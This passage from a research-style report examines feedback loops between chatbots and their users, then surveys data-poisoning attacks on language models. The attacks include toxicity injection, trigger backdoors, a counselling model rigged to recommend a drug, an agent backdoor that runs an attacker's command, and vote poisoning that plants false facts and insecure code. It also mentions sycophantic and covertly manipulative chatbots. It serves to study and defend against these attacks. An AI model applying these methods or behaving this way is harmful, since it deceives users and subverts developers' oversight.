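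The labels that let a developer exclude model turns don't help here, because the gardeners wrote the messages themselves. Tastes, political views and turns of phrase could return to the model in the same way.

### Performative prediction

The theory of such loops comes from work on simpler systems. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's later records seem to confirm its judgement.

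Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model's weights *θ*, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as *D*(*θ*). Each new version learns from data that the previous version helped to produce:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

where *ℓ* is the loss on an example *z*. A model is performatively stable if retraining it in this way gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself bring about.

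Their illustration is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic fits a chatbot. Suppose 60% of users would hold a certain view if the chatbot were neutral, and each percentage point by which the chatbot leans beyond 50% moves the users by *ε* points. With *ε* = 0.2, a chatbot that expresses the view 60% of the time raises the users' share to 62%. The next version matches that and raises the share to 62.4%. Both settle at

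$$p^{*} = 0.5 + \frac{0.1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

which is 62.5%. With *ε* = 0.5 they would settle at 70%, and with *ε* = 0.8 everyone would end up holding the view.

At the stable point the chatbot matches its users exactly, so a developer who compares the two finds no error. The optimal point is no better for the users, and neither point depends on whether the view is true. With *ε* = 0.2 and squared error as the loss, the optimal point is 66.7%, because people who agree with one another are easier to predict.

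Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In this general version, *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the weights change, *γ* measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and *β* limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks when the condition holds. This means that people's response to the model must be weak relative to how firmly the data determine the best model. If they respond too strongly, retraining can go back and forth forever. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 0 and 1.

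Language models do not meet the condition on *γ*, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any assumption fails. Later results need weaker assumptions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that keeping data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in a broader class of problems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a large family of algorithms that learn continuously converges to stability however the data respond, though neither result guarantees that the stable point is a good one.

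The original framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever a developer releases it. But people remember what earlier models told them. If the developer corrected the chatbot's advice on slugs, many gardeners would go on believing the old advice and writing about it.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model users as having beliefs that persist. They propose that feedback between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

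Their formal model has *N* − 1 users and one language model, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user takes a noisy measurement. The language model combines the users' beliefs and sends them the result, which they treat as independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier beliefs. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's confidence, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. If every user starts with one unit of confidence, the model receives (*N* − 1)*λ*₁ units, and each user gets back (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. Lock-in occurs when

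$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Above this threshold, feedback amplifies confidence each round, so confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a constant amount per round. The errors in the first few measurements then outweigh all later evidence. With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. In simulations with the product at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value, whereas at 0.9 the runs approached the true value.

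The result depends heavily on how the model combines its users' beliefs. If it adds up their confidence, having more users makes lock-in easier. If training averages over users, *λ*₁ is closer to 1/(*N* − 1), which reduces the product to *λ*₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the model more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group, and they leave open how far fact-checking would counteract the loop.

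A model can also avoid double-counting if it has a record of where each report came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to use such a record. After eight retellings of the same evidence, their confidence had drifted about 90% less than that of models with ordinary training. But these models received the record in their input, and a chat log has no record of where a gardener picked up a belief.

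Users' preferences can lock in too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes users who choose their favourites among a model's outputs. The model trains on their choices, and their tastes then move towards what it produces. Without outside data, called anchor data, an output with a large enough initial lead eventually takes over. With enough anchor data, every starting point leads to the same mixture of outputs. In one experiment, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes among generated images from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When 90% of each batch was anchor data, the ten categories of image stayed roughly equal.

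In that experiment, however, the users' tastes started entirely on aeroplanes and moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round. The takeover therefore mostly shows the effect of selection by people with almost fixed tastes. The convergence proof is also very conservative. At the experiment's settings, it would apply only if fewer than about one training example in ten billion came from the model, while in practice a share of 10% did no visible harm.

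### Do users move?

The best-known evidence that models change their users comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). In its first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

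Fifty new people then did the task with the network. On each trial they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the network and 56.3% while they did, a rise of 0.84 standard deviations. By the last of six blocks, the figure was 61.4%. Another group saw answers from people instead of the network, and their judgements did not change significantly. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person became biased more slowly, so both the answers and the label "AI" contributed to the bias.

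The network exaggerated the original bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. A classifier can label every ambiguous photograph "nurse" for the same reason.

Two further experiments found smaller effects:

- In the first, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. A program that overestimated by 25 points raised their own average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (0.28 standard deviations). In a follow-up in which 50 people met only this program, the bias rose by 5 points (0.72 standard deviations).
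- In the second, 100 people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. After they saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of them White men, they chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The change was 0.46 standard deviations larger than in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

A program that always reported the dots correctly also improved people's answers, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People believed it had influenced them more than the biased program had, although the two effects were equally large. A loop between people and models can therefore spread knowledge as well as error, and people may not notice which they are absorbing.

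Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects last. They also did not train a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced, so they did not test the full feedback loop.

Language models can shift opinions as well as quick judgements. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which changed both what they wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants' beliefs changed by 15.8 percentage points on average after conversations with a language model. That figure counts movement in either direction, so it overstates how far the models pulled people one way. In a more informative comparison between groups, people whose chatbot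 had a harmful hidden aim were twice as likely to shift towards the harmful belief.

A chatbot can make people overconfident without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how a model can leave users certain of an idea on little evidence by showing them only examples that confirm it.

Wording appears to spread from models to users too. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people kept using a word they had picked up from an AI after the conversation ended. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate and selective rise, in unscripted speech, in words that language models favour, but concludes that proving the cause would require following individual speakers for a long time.

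A model can also change who uses it without changing anyone's mind. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group the model serves badly will send it fewer messages, leaving less data from that group to train the next version. People may also choose a chatbot that suits their politics. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they earned money for accurate answers.

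### Does the changed text enter training?

Much of what users write can end up in training data, since the main consumer chatbots train on conversations by default. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that text repeats something users got from a model. The companies may not know either, because people rarely say where an opinion came from.

Researchers have better estimates for public text, which developers use in pre-training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and that models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) examines 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer sites, many of which restricted AI-written answers. Words that language models overuse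 appeared about 14% more often than their earlier trend predicted. The use of these words rose about 29% relative to matched ordinary words on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and did not rise on the third where people edited them most.

These counts include both passages that a model wrote and a person posted, and passages by people who have started to write like a model. Liu could not observe who had used AI. A developer could in principle filter out the model-written passages, but the others are human writing, and filtering them out would remove the writing of the people who use chatbots most.

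### Does training pass the change on?

Fine-tuning can teach a model its users' opinions. Törnberg and colleagues gave two copies of the same model preference training on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. The feedback for one copy came from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the feedback for the other came from one that was 90% Republican. On new questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all five runs with each model, the differences followed party lines on average.

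The researchers chose the lopsided split and strong training settings to make the effect visible, not to match the audiences of real chatbots. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on less than 4% of the questions. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, pooling the feedback so that both copies learned from the same audience reduced disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

A model may learn users' beliefs even if they never state them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on reactions can be enough, though many of the training sentences still contained clues to the belief.

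A loop also requires the change to last or grow over several rounds, and the evidence on this is more reassuring. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. Each model then wrote training data for the next. When imitation training restarted from the original model each round, the traits usually persisted or faded. A trait grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. When imitation training did strengthen a trait, the model usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing little except emojis.

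In preference training, by contrast, some traits grew reliably when the researchers kept updating the same model and always preferred its latest replies to the original model's. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented this, so continuous updating looks riskier than building each release from the same starting point. But the experiment did not include users. A restart resets only the model, so people who had already adopted a trait would bring it back in their messages.

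### Tests of the whole loop

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) states that the loop closes and that biases compound with each generation of models. The evidence is much stronger for the separate steps than for that conclusion. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats a tighter loop between people and chatbots only as a hypothesis.

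Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, playing people with opinions on four disputed questions from Reddit. Another copy played an expert, who read all their opinions and sent back a summary. The group converged near one end of the scale on all four questions. The expert only read the opinions as input, so no model's weights changed. The researchers also told the other copies how much to trust the expert.

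Such agents also may not behave like people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments. The models changed their stances more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. Pohl and colleagues are most critical of simulations that start from unrealistic opinions. Qiu and colleagues took their agents' starting opinions from real posts, which partly addresses this criticism, but small errors in each update could still add up over 200 rounds.

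Their analysis of WildChat, which covers 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year, comes closer to real use. The researchers arranged the conversations' concepts in a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed for two of the switches and were mixed for the third. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

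A new version might narrow what people write about for reasons unrelated to training on chats, for instance because it is better at certain tasks and draws more requests for them. OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations at all. Qiu and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter if the conversations resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, but they do not know why diversity fell and call their evidence preliminary. The measure also tracks the subjects people mention, and these can narrow while opinions stay just as varied.

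Törnberg and colleagues simulated a feedback loop driven by users' choice of chatbot. In each round, 5,000 simulated users picked one of four models by political fit, and each model moved towards its own audience while a fixed pull drew it back towards a shared baseline. Small initial differences between the models could grow, but only if users cared enough about fit and models learned strongly enough from feedback. When the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback among the models, the differences largely disappeared. Their experiments were consistent with values of these two factors on both sides of the threshold for growth, so the simulation doesn't predict whether real chatbots will diverge.

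The researchers have not tested whether people would notice the differences this training creates and choose between the models accordingly. They propose a blind test in which people choose between the two trained copies. To test the loop through users' beliefs, Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials on their own chatbots, since they can follow the same users for much longer than outsiders can. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some people, then compare what those people later write with what others write.

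## Poisoning through what users write

The gardeners who believed in coffee grounds could introduce errors into a model, but nobody would call them attackers. Other people write to chatbots, or publish text for them to find, because they want to change the chatbots' answers. It is often hard to decide which of these people are poisoning the data.

### Influence or poisoning?

Some people plant false claims as a joke. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. He based the ranking on a championship that does not exist, yet leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, the chatbots had probably found the page by searching the web, since new training rarely reaches users that quickly. If users repeated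 the same joke in thousands of chats, it could affect the weights of a model trained on them.

Suppose members of a patients' group believe doctors overlook their illness, and agree to mention it whenever they ask a chatbot about tiredness. They want to change the model, but they believe what they write and may be right. A software company could likewise have its staff praise its product in their chats without writing anything untrue.

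Some protesters want to damage AI models by corrupting their training data. Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted data. A source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement with the same aim.

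The purpose of propaganda is harder to establish. DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pre-training. The audit found material from Pravda and Glassbridge, which the lab treats as state-adjacent propaganda. Whoever wrote this material may have intended it for human readers, future models or both.

| Who writes | Wants to change the model | Acts with others | Writes falsehoods |
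|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Perhaps | Not usually | Yes |
| Patients' group | Yes | Yes | Not knowingly |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Protesters | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Gardeners | No | No | Yes, sincerely |

Published definitions of poisoning differ on which of these features matter. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) requires an adversary who intentionally manipulates the data. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) also requires the examples to be "malicious or fabricated". *Optimus* (2025), a paper on removing toxicity during fine-tuning, allows for "incidental" poisoning with no adversary, as when a developer collects posts from a forum full of abuse. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) uses the word for ordinary conversations that corrupt an assistant's stored memory, with no attacker and no change to the weights.

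Falsehood is a poor test of poisoning, because honest users often write false things and a company can shift a model by repeating true ones. Coordination is not much better, because one person can poison a dataset alone, and the gardeners' messages look coordinated only because they share a source.

Defining poisoning by intent comes closest to the word's ordinary meaning, but it would count the patients' group as poisoners, which seems harsh if its members ask real questions about their own health. Pretence is a more reasonable test. Under it, the patients would be poisoning the model if they invented conversations purely for it to train on, and the company's staff would be doing so if they posed as customers.

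A filter that checks one message at a time can't tell a customer from an employee posing as one, because both can write the same sentence. Detecting coordination requires comparing many messages or accounts, and detecting a falsehood requires checking the claim against outside evidence. Such filters therefore look for other features, such as insults, and catch poison only when it contains them. Intent still matters to a developer because attackers, unlike mistaken but honest users, change what they write to get past a filter.

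### What an attacker controls

Attackers who work through chat have less control than most poisoning research assumes. They can open accounts and write what they like, but they don't write the model's replies or have access to the training process. They also don't know which conversations the developer will select, and the rest of the data comes from other people's conversations.

How much an attacker can do from this position depends largely on the switch *m*_t, which determines whether the model learns to write the user turns. If it does, attackers can write text that the model will learn to copy. If user turns serve only as context, attackers have to get the model to produce the unwanted reply, and that reply must then be selected for training. They can also use ratings and corrections to try to influence how the developer judges replies.

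People without access to the training process can poison a model through public comment sections as well as through chat. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text planted in these sections survives the extraction and quality filtering that developers apply to web pages. The effects of planted text remained measurable in models of every size tested.

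### Toxicity injection in 2023

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) tested how easily hostile users could make a chatbot abusive if its developer regularly retrained it on its conversations. The paper cites Tay as a real case, although Microsoft never disclosed whether Tay's weights changed.

They used two small chatbots. They made one, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a 140-million-parameter language model on 13,118 dialogues from websites for English learners. The other was a compact version of the original BlenderBot, which Meta trained on carefully chosen conversations that showed empathy, knowledge and personality.

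Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and automated agents played the hostile ones. The researchers then fine-tuned each chatbot on 60,000 user messages, each with the turns just before it, and repeated this five times with different samples. They left out the chatbot's own replies to keep it from relearning its mistakes. It therefore learned to write what users had written, including the insults.

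The hostile agents took their insults from a collection of abusive tweets, a chatbot the researchers had trained on toxic Reddit comments, or a general language model they had told to be rude. The table gives the share of toxic replies when the agents used the trained chatbot, which was the most effective method for producing toxic replies to harmless messages.

| Threads poisoned | DD-BART, harmless messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
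|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 7.6% | 60.5% | 40.1% |

These figures are probably too low, because the classifier that judged the replies missed about a third of toxic text. Even so, polite users of a lightly poisoned chatbot would rarely have noticed anything. Rude users would notice at a much lower poisoning rate, since with only 1% of threads poisoned, DD-BART already answered about one in ten toxic messages with abuse. To poison 30% of threads, attackers would have to hold nearly half as many conversations as all other users combined, which is possible on a small service but hardly on ChatGPT.

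The attack also worked much better when the insults fit the conversation. With 30% of threads poisoned, DD-BART answered 22% of harmless messages with abuse when the insults were written in response to the conversation, but only 1.5% when they were taken at random from the tweets.

In a second set of attacks, the agents tried to plant a backdoor that would make the chatbot abusive when a message contained a trigger. DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of these messages when 10% of the data was poisoned, but the attack had almost no effect at 1%. Text classifiers were easier to attack, with earlier work reaching over 99% success with 10% of the data poisoned.

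BlenderBot at first seemed nearly immune, with a rate of just 2% even at 30%. More repetitive insults raised this to 99.5%, although a search for duplicates would catch them more easily. Weeks and colleagues suspect that careful training data made BlenderBot more resilient. That is plausible, but BlenderBot was also larger and they trained it with different settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

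Filtering the training data worked well until the attackers adapted. Before training, removing messages flagged by a toxicity classifier cut the rate at which DD-BART replied abusively from 22% to zero for harmless messages and from 61% to 6% for toxic ones. When the attackers altered their messages to evade such classifiers, without access to the developer's own, the rates rose to 8% and 37%. Filtering the chatbot's replies as well as its training data limited the rate for toxic messages to 18% under the altered attack.

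The altered attack was much less effective at planting a backdoor in BlenderBot, where the training filter kept the rate below 3%. But a developer also has to guess what kind of abuse to expect. A filter trained only on insults caught 70% of the hostile messages sent to DD-BART, while one trained on several kinds of abuse caught 97%.

Both chatbots are tiny by current standards, and simulated users may be easier to imitate than real ones. The study treated every conversation separately, so it did not test whether a developer could find the attackers by looking at their accounts. Most importantly, the chatbots learned to write the user turns, unlike current assistants.

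### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

The 2023 experiment always used a training set of the same size, so it could not show whether the number of hostile messages or their share of the data mattered. The answer determines whether a large service is safer than a small one. If poison had to make up 0.1% of the data, an attacker would need 100 examples among 100,000 conversations and 10,000 among 10 million. But if a fixed number is enough, a larger dataset offers no extra protection.

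In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pre-training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They generally gave the larger models more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, in which gibberish followed a trigger. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest.

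A likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them teaches the model very little about what should follow it and does not counteract the poison. By the same reasoning, the poisoned share of the data probably still matters when an attacker wants to change the model's behaviour in general. Each friendly reply to a harmless message trains the model against answering such messages with abuse, just as users outside the busy minority offset that minority's opinions.

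Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on chats. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. For *n* training examples, of which *β* are poisoned, they fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

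Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, so the success rate soon gets close to 1. The size of the dataset hardly matters. By this formula, an attack on 100,000 examples takes only about five more poisoned ones than an attack on 1,000. The researchers point out that other formulas might fit the results equally well.

The number does depend on how the developer trains the model. It rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its original value. The order of the training examples also matters. In a similar test on Meta's Llama 3.1, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning faded almost completely after 100,000 clean examples.

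The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026), which tried to make an agent use its tools in a hidden way, needed far more. None of its runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, chance differences between training runs decided the outcome.

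These are the numbers of poisoned examples that have to reach training, so an attacker working through chat may have to send more. If a developer trains on a randomly chosen fraction *s* of eligible conversations and the attack needs *n* of them, the attacker has to hold about *n*/*s* conversations. With *n* = 250 and *s* = 1%, that is 25,000. Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their data included rather than producing enough of it.

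Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that shared one detail. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written in reply to prompts without that detail. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when the detail appeared in the prompt and never otherwise.

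Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the German goes with the task or with the detail, while the clean lists show that it doesn't go with the task. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. But a chat log usually contains many ordinary conversations that resemble the attacker's. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it without those conversations could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

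### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

The figure of 250 documents does not apply directly to a chatbot that learns from its users. Producing gibberish after a trigger is easy to learn and does little harm, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The poisoned documents were also about 1,700 tokens each, which is longer than the messages a chat user writes. The attacker wrote both the trigger and the gibberish, whereas a chat user writes only one side of the exchange.

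Later training may also remove what a model learned in pre-training. When Souly and colleagues retrained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of the correct behaviour, the attack's success rate fell below 30%, and in a model they had poisoned during pre-training it fell almost to zero. However, those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer can't write such examples without knowing what an attacker has planted.

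Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful backdoor can survive ordinary later training. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by running a command that would give the attacker control of the machine. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test requests, compared with 13% for the smallest. With the other kind, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

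That attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, more than 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The largest model still sometimes produced the command when the share of poison was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. A small amount of poison can therefore plant a serious backdoor, but the number of documents that reliably produces gibberish is a poor guide to how often such a backdoor will work.

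Poisoned chats enter training at a later stage, so they have to compete with behaviour the model has already learned. But the model also gets less training on clean data between that stage and release.

### Backdoors planted through dialogue

In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) tested a backdoor in models that act as psychological counsellors. When a client used a certain phrase, the model was supposed to recommend a specific antidepressant. The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two Chinese collections of counselling dialogues, adding 500 poisoned dialogues each time. The attack worked in 82% to 92% of tests with the phrase, and almost never without it. With 100 poisoned dialogues, it worked in 8% to 19% of tests with the phrase.

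Xia and colleagues report that less than 0.6% of the turns in their training data were poisoned. Each poisoned dialogue contained just one harmful reply, so the share of poisoned dialogues was much higher, about 10% in one training set and 17% in the other. The attackers also had more control than a chatbot's users. The researchers assume that two people work together, one posing as the client and the other as the counsellor, so the attackers write the replies that the model learns to imitate. This could happen where a developer buys or collects dialogues between people, but in an ordinary chat log the developer's own model writes the counsellor's replies.

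In a more ambitious version, the backdoor was meant to make the model keep steering the client towards professional help or medication over 15 replies. Poisoned models did so in 75% to 93% of their replies, but much of this was normal behaviour for a counsellor. Clean models given the same conversations did so in 43% to 67% of theirs. The backdoor therefore added 8 to 50 percentage points, and the difference mostly shrank as the conversation went on. The researchers used a simulated client, and other language models judged the replies.

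Two content filters based on word rules removed none of the poisoned dialogues, and a language model trained to detect unsafe replies removed at most 0.6%. The 2023 attackers had to disguise their insults, but a counsellor's suggestion of medication contains nothing obvious for a filter to detect, because many honest counsellors suggest it too.

Defences applied after training did somewhat better. In the one configuration tested, blocking replies that a safety model flagged cut the simple attack's success rate from 84% to 57%, and reinforcement learning with a safety reward cut it to 51%. Preference training on general safety examples left it at 85%. Such examples had also done little for Williams and colleagues' chatbot.

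## Poisoning through ratings and corrections

Ordinary users can't write a chatbot's replies, as the attackers in the counselling experiment did, but they can reward one with a thumbs-up.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons developers have had for thinking that training on user ratings is safe. First, users can rate only what the model has already written. Second, many people submit ratings, so honest ones should outweigh a few malicious ones. Third, earlier research had mostly found that preference training changes a model's tone and its willingness to refuse, not what it knows. The paper's experiments cast doubt on all three, though the evidence against the second is the weakest.

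### How a vote can plant a claim

Although users don't write the replies, they can determine most of a reply through the prompt. A model asked to repeat a false sentence will usually do so. A thumbs-up for that reply would achieve little, because the model was almost certain to repeat the sentence anyway.

Hilel and colleagues simulated an attacker whose prompts led the model to give a false reply on some attempts and a harmless one on others. The attacker upvoted the false replies or downvoted the harmless ones. After training on these votes, the model often preferred the false claim when answering ordinary questions too.

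The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Williams and colleagues also used. For a prompt *x*, a reply *y* and a vote *f*, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, the loss is

$$L = 1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-z_0\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term *r* compares the reply's probability under the current and starting models, and *z*₀ measures how far the model has moved overall. *β* sets the balance between following the votes and staying close to the starting model.

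When training begins, *r* is zero for every reply, so the formula gives every thumbs-up the same weight. The effect of a vote still depends on how likely the reply was. Suppose only two replies are possible, and the model gives the false one with probability *p* = *σ*(*s*), where *s* is a score that training can raise or lower. A thumbs-up for the false reply raises *s* in proportion to 1 − *p*. But the attacker gets the false reply in only a share *p* of attempts, so the average effect of an attempt is proportional to

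$$p\,(1-p)$$

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when the two replies are equally likely. When the harmful reply has a probability of 1% or 99%, the product is about 0.01, so an attempt at even odds has about 25 times the effect. At 1% the attacker hardly ever gets a harmful reply to reward, and at 99% the model has almost nothing left to learn. If the attacker also presses thumbs-down on the harmless replies, the effect doubles at every value of *p* and is still largest at even odds.

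What the model learns from the attacker also has to carry over to conversations the attacker never takes part in. This is more likely if the attacker's conversations resemble those where the attacker wants the false claim to appear. When Hilel and colleagues made the two sets of conversations more similar, the attack's success rate rose from 51% to 65%.

### What the votes achieved

The researchers used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, and took their ordinary votes from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They tried to plant facts about made-up animals, false financial news, and a habit of switching off a security check in code that connects to a cryptocurrency exchange. In most tests, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a planted statement and a normal one, and counted the more probable statement as its choice, instead of having the model write an answer.

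| What the attacker planted | Poisoned votes | Ordinary votes | Chosen without poison | Chosen with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

Even without poisoning, Zephyr preferred the false news headlines 34% of the time, a high baseline that Hilel and colleagues attribute to the weakness of such a small model. The attack more than doubled that rate.

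In a separate test where the attacker could also write the replies, the model chose the planted animal facts 97% of the time. Limiting an attacker to votes therefore weakens the attack but does not prevent it. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed close to 60% throughout, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

The attack did much worse on open questions, though, which are what people usually ask chatbots. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples, the invented facts appeared in only 16% of the model's free answers, as judged by GPT-4o. The insecure code appeared in 60%.

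A model can assign a planted sentence a higher probability than one particular alternative and still be more likely to write any of a hundred other sentences. The code may have fared better because it differs from normal code in only one setting, which leaves the model few alternatives. An invented animal needs a whole description that the model would otherwise never write.

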